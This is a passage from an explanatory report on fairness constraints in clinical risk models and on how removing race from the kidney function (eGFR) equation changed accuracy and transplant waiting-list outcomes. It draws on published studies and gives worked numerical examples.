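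Levelling down is a predictable result of how developers choose models. A rule of equal sensitivity doesn't specify a level, so 90% in both groups satisfies it, as does 10%. Developers usually pick the most accurate model among those that are equal enough. Closing a gap loses the least accuracy when it changes the predictions the model was least certain about. Both groups contain patients with such predictions, so the procedure changes some from negative to positive in the worse-served group and some from positive to negative in the better-served one. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-served group would require changing predictions that were more likely to be right.

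With one threshold for groups C and D, the model classifies 1,210 of the 2,000 patients correctly. Equalizing sensitivity by lowering group D's threshold reduces that to 902, while equalizing it by raising group C's threshold increases it to 1,450. A developer who must equalize sensitivity and wants the highest accuracy will therefore take treatment away from group C. Flagging nobody would be even more accurate, with 1,830 patients classified correctly and a sensitivity of zero in both groups. This is because accuracy gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a needless prescription, whereas the 7.5% threshold gives it about twelve times as much.

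Mittelstadt and colleagues found levelling down in two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran the toolkits' own tutorial examples, one with small changes, on income and credit data. In each case the toolkit reached parity partly by making the model perform worse for the better-performing group. Developers can easily miss this because the usual report gives only the gap between groups, not each group's own figure. A later section discusses the moral question of whether levelling down could ever be justified.

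### Experiments with patient records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) ran the first large test of fairness penalties on medical data in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They studied 25 combinations of database, clinical outcome and patient characteristic, with outcomes including death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. For each combination, they trained models with six versions of a fairness penalty at increasing strengths. Penalizing differences between groups' scores worsened several measures of performance within groups in almost every combination, rather than simply moving accuracy from one group to another. The effects on calibration gaps varied across combinations.

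In a second experiment at Stanford, researchers built a new ten-year risk model using data on 25,619 people from six American heart studies. They compared two ways of adjusting it for four groups: Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men. The first, group recalibration, corrects each group's scores separately so that they match the observed rates. The second adds a penalty during training for unequal error rates at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds.

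| | Unadjusted model | Group recalibration | Equalized odds penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk of people who score 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Real risk of people who score 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |

The penalty brought false positive rates closer together. At the 7.5% threshold, their standard deviation across the four groups fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But a doctor who used the penalized model to tell a patient his risk was 20% would have been wrong by a factor of two. The AUROC, which reflects only ranking, fell only slightly, from 0.827 to 0.822.

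Recalibration, by contrast, made the scores more accurate at the 7.5% threshold in every group, but the spread in false negative rates there rose from 2.0 to 3.8 points. At the 20% threshold, the original model overestimated Black men's risk by 3.3 points, while the recalibrated model underestimated it by 7.1 points, probably because few people in the data had risks that high. The estimates at 20% are imprecise for all the models, so the 43.6% figure is better read as "far above 20%" than as an exact rate.

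The statin study by Pfohl and colleagues followed in 2022 and measured net benefit directly. It used a large database of American insurance claims and included patients aged 40 to 75 who had no history of heart disease or statin use and had visited a doctor by the end of 2008. The researchers compared ordinary training on everyone's data with separate models for each group, penalties for unequal performance, and methods that focus on the worst-served group. They checked the results by race, ethnicity and sex, and for patients with diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis.

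No method consistently gave the groups more net benefit than ordinary training. A few did slightly better for some groups, in each case because they were better calibrated near the threshold. Once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to allow for miscalibration, no method beat ordinary training for any group.

In this dataset, ordinary training produced a model that somewhat overestimated risk. A weak equalized odds penalty happened to correct this, with little or no loss of net benefit. A strong penalty made error rates nearly equal across racial and ethnic groups but clearly reduced net benefit in every group. Most of that loss came from miscalibration, so adjusting the thresholds recovered most of it. But the adjustment also brought back the gaps in error rates, which ended up at least as large as under ordinary training.

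An alternative to equalizing performance is to train the model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried several ways of doing this on hospital records, including those of 212,140 Stanford patients. With few exceptions, ordinary training on all the data did as well or better for every group. They concluded that improving on ordinary training may require more data or less noisy data.

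### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended these results to medical images. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, examined the three best entries in a 2020 competition to detect melanoma. The winner's overall AUROC was 0.949, but the models often overestimated risk, which can send a patient for a needless biopsy, and they had calibration problems on images from a new set of patients. Fairness tests of such models usually compare AUROC across groups, and a test that used only AUROC would miss these problems.

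An image model converts an X-ray into a list of numbers and makes its prediction from those. The patient's sex or race can often be inferred from these numbers, even if nobody trained the model to detect it, and many researchers have tried to remove this information in the hope of making the model fairer. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, September 2026) tested this approach.

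There are two ways to remove it. A developer can make the numbers follow the same distribution in men and women overall, so that the model flags equal shares of each (demographic parity). Or the developer can match the distributions separately among patients with the disease and patients without it, which leads to equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues tried both on chest X-rays, after removing half the women with the disease from the data so that base rates would differ. These are their results for oedema (fluid in the lungs).

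| | Ordinary training | Matched overall | Matched by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gap in share flagged | 15 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Gap in error rates | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 8 points | 16 points | 13 points |
| Gap in average over- or underestimation | 1 point | 10 points | 7 points |

The ordinary model's scores were off by about the same amount for men and women, but both methods made those amounts differ. The first three rows don't show this difference, so on their own they make both methods look successful. Results for an enlarged heart were similar. Neither method removed all trace of the patient's sex, so complete removal might have had larger effects.

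Accuracy fell much more in five non-medical datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, where matching overall lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19. Some loss is unavoidable under demographic parity when base rates differ. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have the outcome, a model that flags 20% of each group must misclassify at least 10% of each. Whatever share it flags, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Matching by diagnosis lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03 in most of these datasets, which suggests that ordinary models carry more demographic information than accurate prediction requires.

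### When developers and doctors respond to the rule

The experiments so far measure how parity affects a model when the dataset is fixed. A legal requirement for parity could also change how much developers invest in a model and how often doctors use it. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) built a mathematical model of these effects in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*. They start from a 2024 US federal rule that bars federally funded healthcare providers from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. The rule doesn't require equal accuracy, but they examine what would happen if a law did.

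In their model, a doctor chooses between two treatments, one of which is right for the patient. She starts out with some confidence in one of them, and can consult an AI tool before she decides. Each use burdens the patient with something such as a fee or discomfort, and brings the doctor some income or prestige. The developer earns a fee per use and decides how accurate to make the tool for each of two groups. Accuracy costs more to achieve for the disadvantaged group, for which good data is scarcer.

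Without a mandate for equal accuracy, the developer makes the tool more accurate for the advantaged group. A mandate leads the developer to choose a single accuracy level between the two groups' original levels. Because improving accuracy for the disadvantaged group is expensive, the shared level is closer to that group's original level, and most of the gap closes because the tool becomes less accurate for the advantaged group.

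The following numbers satisfy the model's conditions. The right treatment is worth 100 points to the patient, and each use of the tool takes away 10. The doctor values her own reward for using the tool as much as 8.5 points of patient benefit. The groups are the same size, accuracy is four times as expensive to improve for the disadvantaged group, and there is no legal liability. Suppose that, at the developer's fee, accuracy without a mandate is 70% for the advantaged group and 55% for the disadvantaged group. A mandate for equal accuracy then makes it 58% for both.

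| | Advantaged, no mandate | Advantaged, mandate | Disadvantaged, no mandate | Disadvantaged, mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 58% | 55% | 58% |
| Share of patients for whom the doctor uses the tool | 37% | 13% | 7% | 13% |
| Average effect per use, in points | +0.75 | −5.25 | −6.75 | −5.25 |
| Average effect per patient in the group | +0.28 | −0.68 | −0.47 | −0.68 |

Both groups end up worse off, the advantaged group because the tool got worse for them. The tool got slightly better for the disadvantaged group, so the doctor uses it almost twice as often for those patients, but it still does them more harm than good.

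That second result depends on the doctor being rewarded for using AI. In this version of the model, which leaves out liability, a mandate can harm the disadvantaged group only if the tool already left those patients worse off, on average, than the doctor's unaided judgement would. Luan and colleagues note that disadvantaged patients would gain from the mandate if using AI cost the doctor something instead of paying her. They would also gain if the developer earned enough per use to invest more, which in the example takes a fee about 54% higher. The model is therefore as much a reason not to pay doctors to use poor tools as a reason not to require equal accuracy.

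The example leaves out liability. Suppose the doctor may have to pay if a tool is less accurate for disadvantaged patients and she follows its wrong recommendation for one of them. She then consults the tool for fewer of these patients. As the liability grows, the developer has more reason to improve accuracy for them, and eventually makes the tool equally accurate for everyone. For a middle range of fees, disadvantaged patients' access to the tool first falls and then recovers as liability grows. These results are theoretical, and Luan and colleagues did not test them on the behaviour of real doctors or companies.

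### Where the case against parity is weaker

The argument for a single threshold relies on calibration, but a score can be calibrated even if it gives everyone the base rate. In group D, that score would be 7%, so nobody would reach the 7.5% threshold and net benefit would fall from 13.5 to zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration can't detect benefit that a better model would have delivered. A gap in sensitivity would at least prompt someone to ask why the model finds no cases in group D.

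Their results also assume there is no label bias. If a third of group D's heart attacks were missing from the records, people with a recorded risk of 6% would have a real risk of 9%, and a threshold of 7.5% would wrongly leave them untreated.

The harm and benefit of treatment may also differ between groups. If side effects made needless treatment twice as harmful in group D, the best threshold there would be 14%, and patients in that group with a 10% risk should not be treated. Using different thresholds would then be correct, but the difference should be based on how treatment affects those patients, and it would equalize error rates only by coincidence.

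Limited resources are the hardest case. Suppose a clinic can treat only 300 of the 2,000 patients in groups C and D. Net benefit is highest if it treats everyone with a 20% risk, which means 250 people from group C and 50 from group D. Compared with treating everyone above 7.5%, group C loses 19% of its net benefit and group D loses half. The clinic could share the shortage more evenly, but for every ten places it moved from patients at 20% to patients at 10%, about one fewer person who needs treatment would get it. Because patients are now competing for places, the decision has become polar, and a calibrated score can't settle how the clinic should divide them.

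## What did removing race do to the accuracy of kidney function estimates?

In 2021, American kidney specialists replaced an equation that used the patient's race with one that didn't. The change is an unusually good test of what is lost in pursuing equality, because researchers can check both equations against a direct measurement of the glomerular filtration rate (GFR). They inject a marker such as iohexol and track how fast the kidneys clear it. This is slow and expensive, so most patients get an estimate (eGFR) from a blood test instead. GFR is given in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface, called "points" here.

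### Why creatinine reflects more than kidney function

The usual blood test for kidney function measures creatinine, a waste product made by muscles. The kidneys filter creatinine out of the blood, so it builds up when they work poorly. But the level also depends on how much creatinine the body produces. *Impact of the choice of biomarkers and equations to estimate kidney function* (Delanaye, Gama and Stehle, 2025) lists muscle mass and diet among the influences. A muscular young man and a frail old woman can have the same creatinine level but very different kidney function, which is why the equations include age and sex.

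American studies also found that Black patients had higher creatinine, on average, than other patients with the same measured GFR. An equation that ignored this difference would underestimate Black patients' kidney function. The 1999 Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) equation therefore raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2%. Its successor, the 2009 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) equation, raised it by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

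The multipliers came from regression. CKD-EPI modeled the logarithm of measured GFR using the logarithm of creatinine and terms for age, sex and race. Adding a term to a logarithm multiplies the original quantity, so a race term of about 0.148 became a factor of 1.159.

The data behind these factors had weaknesses. Only 12% of the MDRD patients were Black, and study staff decided who counted as Black, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. The 2009 equation used data on 8,254 people, 2,601 of them Black. About 70% of the Black participants came from a single study, mostly of people who already had kidney disease, according to *Time for some new Equations* (2021) from NephJC, an online journal club for kidney specialists.

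### The 2009 and 2021 equations

Both equations compare the patient's creatinine (Scr, in mg/dl) with a reference value κ, which is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women.

2009: eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

2021: eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

The exponent α applies only when creatinine is below the reference value. It is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women in the 2009 equation, and −0.302 and −0.241 in the 2021 equation.

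For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7 mg/dl, about four times the reference value, the "min" term equals 1 and drops out. The 2009 equation gives 141 × 0.181 × 0.700, or about 18. If he is Black, multiplying by 1.159 raises that to about 21. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.183 × 0.733, or about 19, whatever his race. These differences are small, but American doctors can list a patient for a transplant once his eGFR falls to 20, so under the 2009 equation this man would have met the threshold only if he was not Black.

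### How far off each equation was

CKD-EPI tested its equations on data it had not used to fit them, from 4,050 adults in 12 studies. Of these adults, 14.3% were Black. It also tested the 2009 equation without its race multiplier, a shortcut that some American hospitals had already taken. These are the median errors, in points.

| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Differential bias |
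|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Removing race more than doubled the differential bias and reversed its direction. The 2009 equation slightly overestimated Black participants' kidney function relative to everyone else's, whereas both race-free versions underestimated it.

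The last two rows have the same differential bias because both versions give the same estimate to any two people with the same age, sex and creatinine. Refitting such an equation moves everyone's estimates in the same direction. Compared with dropping the multiplier, the 2021 equation raised estimates by about 3.5 points in both groups, which halved the error for Black participants but introduced an error for everyone else. The share of Black people in the data used to fit the equation determines how the error is split between the groups.

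The increase in differential bias is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence intervals, 1.3 to 5.0 points for the 2009 equation and 5.6 to 9.5 for the 2021 equation, do not overlap. But only 579 participants were Black, and only 14 of those had a measured GFR below 30, so the test provides little evidence about Black patients with kidneys as weak as those of the man in the example.

### Which equation is the equal one?

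If equality means that two people with the same test results get the same estimate, both race-free versions meet that standard by design, and the 2009 equation does not.

Equal performance could instead mean that Black and non-Black patients with equally healthy kidneys get the same estimate on average. Differential bias measures this, and the 2009 equation had the least of the three. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the debate overlooked this point, since the old equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. That's nearly right, though the validation found a gap of 3.2 points between the groups.

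The 2021 equation does best if equality means errors of the same size, since 3.6 and 3.9 are almost identical. But its estimates are too low for Black participants and too high for everyone else, so the errors don't affect the two groups in the same way. The similarity in size also depends on how the studies measured GFR. When CKD-EPI adjusted for differences in measurement, the 2009 equation became correct for Black participants and too low for everyone else, but the gap between the two groups' errors stayed the same. A similar shift would leave the 2021 equation about 7 points too low for Black participants and close to correct for everyone else.

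Kidney researchers also use P30, the share of estimates that fall within 30% of measured GFR. Under the 2009 equation, P30 was 85.1% for Black participants and 89.5% for non-Black participants. Under the 2021 equation, it was 87.2% and 86.5%, so the gap almost disappeared. More than half of that change came from less accurate estimates for non-Black participants, so this was partly levelling down.

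### Looking for what race stands in for

If researchers knew why creatinine differed by race, they could put the cause into the equation and leave race out. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause in 1,248 Americans with chronic kidney disease whose GFR they had measured directly. Of these participants, 458 were Black. The researchers fitted new equations, all of which included age and sex, on about two-thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest.

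| Other inputs | Median error, Black | Median error, non-Black | Estimates within 10%, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 4.0 too low | 0.9 too high | 31% |
| Creatinine and race | 1.1 too low | 1.0 too low | 42% |
| Creatinine and genetic ancestry | 1.3 too low | 1.1 too low | 42% |
| Cystatin C | 0.3 too low | 0.3 too low | 41% |

Kidney function estimates were as accurate when they used the percentage of a patient's ancestry that was African instead of race. Using ancestry also avoids sorting people into two categories, but it would require genetic testing for a routine blood result.

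Hsu and colleagues found that measured GFR was 12.8% higher in Black participants than in others of the same age, sex and creatinine level. After they adjusted for height, fat-free mass, an electrical measure of body tissue and the amount of creatinine in a day's urine, about two-thirds of the difference remained (8.7%). Body composition therefore explained less of it than many doctors had assumed. They concluded that their data did not support taking race out of creatinine equations. The choice mattered less under a looser standard, however, since 86% of Black participants' creatinine-based estimates fell within 30% of measured GFR with or without race.

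Part of the missing explanation may be genetic. In *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene*, Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025) studied 18,979 Americans with mixed African and European ancestry. Creatinine was higher in people with certain variants near GATM, a gene for an enzyme that helps make creatine. The main variant has a frequency of 41% among people of African ancestry and 0.1% among Europeans. Once the researchers accounted for ten such variants, African ancestry no longer predicted creatinine. However, they relied on medical records to exclude people with kidney disease, and they tested the ten-variant score on the same people they had used to build it.

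Genes are unlikely to explain all of the difference in creatinine between Black and White patients. In *Performance of creatinine-based equations to estimate glomerular filtration rate* (2022), Delanaye, Vidal-Petiot and colleagues matched Black patients with White Europeans of the same age, sex, body mass index and measured GFR. Compared with the White Europeans, creatinine was much higher in Black patients in France, but only slightly higher in patients in Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of Congo. If ancestry alone raised creatinine, the difference should have been at least as large in Africa. Diet may account for some of the gap between the French and African results, but nobody has shown this.

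### Why cystatin C narrows the conflict

Cystatin C is a protein that most cells release into the blood at a fairly steady rate and that the kidneys filter out. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine than others of the same age, sex and measured GFR, but only 0.03% more cystatin C. A developer using creatinine has to choose whether Black and non-Black patients get the same estimate when their test results match or when their kidneys are equally healthy. A single cystatin C equation can do both, because patients with equally healthy kidneys have about the same cystatin C level in both groups.

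CKD-EPI's validation found much the same thing.

| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Differential bias | P30, Black and non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cystatin C alone, no race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 | 84.6% and 88.9% |
| Both markers, with race (2012) | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 | 88.6% and 92.4% |
| Both markers, no race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 90.5% and 90.8% |

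The 2021 equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C is more accurate for Black and non-Black patients than the old creatinine equation with race, and the difference in bias between the two groups is about the same. Some bias remains because the equation still includes creatinine, but creatinine has a smaller effect. The exponent on high creatinine is −0.544, compared with −1.200 in the 2021 creatinine-only equation, so a creatinine level 10.7% higher lowers the estimate by about 5% instead of 11%. Using cystatin C alone nearly eliminates the bias, but more individual estimates are far off.

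Results vary widely between studies. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled six studies that compared Black and non-Black participants. Equations based on cystatin C alone were 0.5 points too high for Black participants and 0.1 too low for others, and P30 was about 85% in both groups. Creatinine equations were 2.1 points too low for Black participants on average, with individual results ranging from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low. That average is hard to interpret because it mixes equations with and without race, whose errors tend to go in opposite directions. The largest underestimate came from a study of potential kidney donors with only 37 Black participants.

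Estimates based on cystatin C can also be inaccurate. In the 2025 review by Delanaye and colleagues, CKD-EPI's cystatin C equation was almost exactly right for a large group of White Europeans but 12.1 points too high for White patients in Rochester, Minnesota. In northern India, it was 3.7 points too low, which was much closer than the 2021 creatinine equation, at 19.2 points too high. The cystatin C test also costs more than the creatinine test, and laboratories have not yet fully standardized it.

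### Why the American task force made the change

In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the use of race in kidney function estimates. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes the six criteria the task force used to judge the options. One was accuracy against measured GFR. The others were whether laboratories had a standardized test, how easily they could adopt the equation, how diverse the people in its data were, how it would affect care and research, and whether it was centred on patients.

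In 2021 the task force recommended that all American laboratories adopt the new creatinine equation immediately. It reasoned that the equation left out race, came from diverse data, needed no new test, performed acceptably and did not disproportionately affect any one group. It also called for wider use of cystatin C, particularly to confirm a doubtful result.

Several objections to the multiplier had little to do with its average accuracy. Race is a crude social category, and the equation did not specify how to classify a patient with one Black parent. NephJC also said that the multiplier delayed care for Black patients, whose kidney disease tends to progress faster, and called its removal long overdue.

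The task force asked whether the equation was accurate enough rather than whether it was the most accurate available. All three creatinine versions had a P30 of at least 85% in both groups, a level that guidelines accept for many decisions. Supporters of the change can also argue that any creatinine estimate is too rough for a few points to matter. NephJC calculates that a patient with an eGFR of 33 could easily have a true value anywhere from 23 to 43, and that the error is larger still for about 15% of patients. Yan and colleagues find that the general inaccuracy of creatinine equations is at least as large as the effect of the race term.

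This argument is sound for one patient but weaker for a population. Random errors largely cancel out because they push some patients above a threshold and others below it, whereas a systematic error of 3.6 points shifts a whole group in the same direction.

### Why Europe declined

The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) advised its laboratories not to adopt the 2021 equation. Delanaye, Schaeffner and colleagues explain why in *The new, race-free, Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Consortium (CKD-EPI) equation*. European laboratories were already supposed to use the 2009 equation without its race multiplier, so they had nothing to remove. They argue that switching would make estimates worse for the White majority to solve an American problem. The European Renal Association took a similar view and wanted to wait for a considerably better equation with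 worldwide support.

The 2022 validation study by Delanaye and colleagues supports the claim about White patients. The researchers also tested an alternative equation from the European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC), which several of them had helped develop. The median errors were as follows.

| Equation | White Europeans | Black Europeans | Black Africans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 1.8 too high | 0.8 too high | 12.2 too high |
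| 2009, no multiplier | 1.8 too high | 6.1 too low | 1.3 too low |
| 2021 | 5.0 too high | 3.6 too low | 2.5 too high |
| EKFC, standard version | 0.6 too low | 6.3 too low | 4.4 too low |
| EKFC, adjusted to the population | 0.6 too low | 0.9 too low | 1.4 too low |

The EFLM statement says that the American multiplier doesn't work for Black people outside the United States. That was clearly true of the African patients, but for the Black Europeans, most of whom were from the Paris area, the equation with the multiplier had the smallest error of the three CKD-EPI versions. Keeping the 2009 equation without the multiplier was better for White Europeans than switching equations, but worse for Black Europeans. Their estimates stayed 6.1 points too low, and switching would have reduced that to 3.6.

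The EKFC equation for adults divides creatinine by Q, the typical creatinine level of healthy people in the population:

eGFR = 107.3 × (Scr/Q)^−1.132 × 0.990^(age − 40)

The exponent is −0.322 when creatinine is below Q, and the age term applies only after 40. For White Europeans, Q is 0.90 for men and 0.70 for women. With Q at 0.90, the 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7 has an eGFR of about 20. Among Black kidney donors in Paris, average creatinine was 1.02 for men and 0.74 for women. Using 1.02 for Q raises his estimate to about 23.

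That is a 15% increase, almost the same as the old race multiplier. The equation has no race term, but a Paris laboratory would have to know which patients were Black to get the accuracy in the last row of the table. The EKFC researchers reply that they take Q from healthy people instead of fitting it as a correction, and that it can differ by sex, unlike the American multiplier. For women, the Paris value raises the estimate by only about 6.5%. The method works most naturally in places like Kinshasa, where a laboratory can use one local value for everyone.

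In 2024 the international body KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes) stopped recommending one equation by default and advised each region to use a validated equation that suits its population. *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation* (Villalvazo, Molinero-Casares and Ortiz, 2025) reports that the 2009, 2021 and EKFC equations all count as validated, and that EFLM now supports a switch to EKFC.

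Switching equations may not improve predictions of who will become seriously ill. *Changing from the CKD-EPI to the EKFC creatinine equation* (Russel, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied both equations to more than 1.7 million adults in Stockholm. EKFC estimates were typically 4.9 points lower, which moved 11% of people into a worse category of kidney function. EKFC was no better at identifying people at risk of kidney failure.

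Sweden doesn't allow health researchers to collect data on ethnicity, so Russel and colleagues used the White Swedish Q for everyone. If Black Swedes resemble Black patients in Paris, using that Q would make their estimates about 6 points too low. The 2022 validation raises the possibility of a personal Q, which is the patient's own creatinine level when healthy and between 20 and 40 years old. A laboratory could then allow for differences in creatinine without asking about race, provided the patient had a blood test years before their kidneys began to fail.

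## Who gained and who lost when the kidney equation changed?

Doctors base many decisions on whether a patient's eGFR is above or below a cut-off, so the new equation changed care mainly for people close to one. If the 50-year-old man in the previous section is Black, the switch brought his estimate below 20, so he can now start earning priority for a transplant. For a Black man of the same age with a creatinine of 2.6 mg/dl, the estimate fell from 32 to 29. Doctors usually stop metformin, a common diabetes drug, when the estimate falls below 30, so if he takes it, his doctor may take him off it.

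### One estimate, many decisions

A lower estimate of kidney function can lead to an earlier diagnosis, a referral to a kidney specialist and a place on the transplant list. It can also stop someone from donating a kidney, reduce a drug dose or keep a patient out of some clinical trials. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* adds that patients with advanced kidney disease may lose access to some scans because the imaging drugs are unsafe for them.

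*National Projections for Clinical Implications of Race-Free Creatinine-Based GFR Estimating Equations* (Diao and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many American adults the change would affect. It scaled up results from 44,360 people who took part in a national health survey between 2001 and 2018 to the whole country.

| Recommended care | Black adults | Non-Black adults |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of chronic kidney disease | 434,000 gain one | 5.51 million lose one |
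| Stage of disease | 584,000 move to a more advanced stage | 4.59 million move to a less advanced stage |
| Referral to a kidney specialist | 41,800 gain one | 75,800 lose one |
| Eligibility to donate a kidney | 246,000 lose it | 3.96 million gain it |
| Drug doses | 222,000 need a lower dose | 1.47 million no longer need one |

The drugs include treatments for high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes, seizures, chronic pain and bacterial infections, according to Pesheva (2022), in *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing*.

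These figures count changed recommendations, which help a patient only if the new estimate is closer to the truth. Because the 2021 equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in everyone else, some of the 434,000 people with a new diagnosis probably have healthy kidneys, and some of the 5.51 million who lose their diagnosis probably have kidney disease. An estimate that is too low can lead doctors to prescribe too little of a drug to treat an illness, and one that is too high can lead them to prescribe a toxic dose. The real number of new diagnoses is also likely to be lower than projected, because doctors normally wait three months to confirm that the disease persists, and the projections don't require this. Diao advises doctors to follow up any large change with another marker or a direct measurement.

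The effect on donation partly offsets the effect on transplant listing. Living donors are often relatives, so disqualifying 246,000 Black adults from donating could leave Black patients with fewer kidneys even as more of them join the list early. Non-Black donors face the opposite risk, because an estimate that is too high could let someone give away a kidney she will later need. The American Society of Transplantation's *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* names donor evaluation as one setting where doctors should consider a more accurate test. But only 62% of the transplant centre staff who answered the society's survey had access to cystatin C testing at their hospitals.

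### How patients earn priority for a kidney

American hospitals allocate hearts, livers and lungs largely by urgency, but the kidney system ranks candidates mainly by waiting time, as the National Academies explain. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules, and a non-profit company, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), runs the list under a federal contract. A court opinion, FindLaw's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, quotes the rule for adults. Waiting time starts on the earliest of these dates:

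- the day the patient joins the list, if their GFR is already 20 or less
- the day their GFR falls to 20 or less, if they are already on the list
- the day they begin regular dialysis.

Each day adds 1/365 of a point to the patient's score, so a year is worth one point.

Time on dialysis counts toward a patient's wait from the first day, even if a hospital registers the patient years later, but a low eGFR counts only once the patient is on the list. Waiting time before dialysis therefore favors patients whose doctors notice the decline and refer them early.

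The old race multiplier shortened that head start for Black patients, though estimates of how much vary. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* found that Black patients with kidney disease reached an eGFR of 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier. Healio's *Black patients coded nonblack in GFR estimation waitlisted earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) describes another study, in which the median delay was half a year.

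### Why one threshold gives unequal waiting time

Even a perfectly accurate equation would not give every group the same waiting time before dialysis, because kidney disease progresses faster in some groups. In the study that Healio describes, eGFR fell by a median of 4.2 points a year in White patients, 6.4 in Black patients and 7.6 in Hispanic patients. At those rates, if everyone joined the list at an eGFR of 20 and started dialysis at 10, a White patient would gain about 29 months of waiting time before dialysis, a Black patient 19 months and a Hispanic patient 16.

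Ku and colleagues (2021) found a gap of about this size in a long-running study of Americans with kidney disease. According to Physician's Weekly, the time between an eGFR of 20 and kidney failure was 32% shorter for Black patients than for White patients when the researchers calculated eGFR from creatinine, and 35% shorter when they used cystatin C.

Ku and colleagues therefore considered a higher listing threshold for Black patients. In the example above, a Black patient would have to join the list at an eGFR of about 25 to get the same 29 months as a White patient. But this would put race back into the rules just as kidney specialists were taking it out of the equation. Hispanic patients would have an equally good claim to a threshold of about 28.

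In 2022 Ku and colleagues tested whether the new race-free equations would narrow the gap. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) gives the average time from an eGFR of 20 to kidney failure.

| 2021 equation | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 23 months | 22 months |
| Creatinine and cystatin C | 21 months | 26 months |

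The creatinine equation almost eliminated the gap, while the equation with both markers left a five-month gap, even though it is more accurate for both groups. Neither gap was statistically significant. The two samples included only 122 and 152 White patients, so the difference between the equations could be due to chance.

It has a plausible explanation, however. A 50-year-old man with an eGFR of 20 under the new creatinine equation would have had about 22 under the 2009 equation if he was Black, and about 19 if he wasn't. If the 2009 equation was right, Black patients listed at the single threshold of 20 have kidney function about three points higher than other patients listed at that threshold. That would be over half of the five-point difference needed in the example. Measuring cystatin C removes much of the error and much of the extra time it creates.

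The 2009 equation may have been inaccurate for patients this ill. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* found that estimates with the multiplier were higher than measured GFR near the transplant threshold. If that is generally true, Black patients listed under the new equation have less of an advantage in kidney function than this calculation suggests. The choice of equation still depends on whether the aim is for patients to join the list with equal kidney function or with equal time left before dialysis.

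### What happened on the waiting list

On 27 July 2022, OPTN banned race-based estimates for transplant listing. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of new listings | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| Black candidates who joined the list before dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
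| Black share of kidney transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Black recipients who had their transplant before dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |

All four figures moved in the intended direction, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the change the ban caused. Black candidates who joined the waiting list in the year after the ban were 3.2 percentage points more likely to get a deceased donor's kidney within a year than those who joined a year earlier. The chance also rose by 3.3 points for Asian candidates, whose estimates had never included the multiplier. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group. From January 2023, the figures also include the effects of a second policy, which gave Black candidates credit for waiting time they had lost.

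### Giving back lost time

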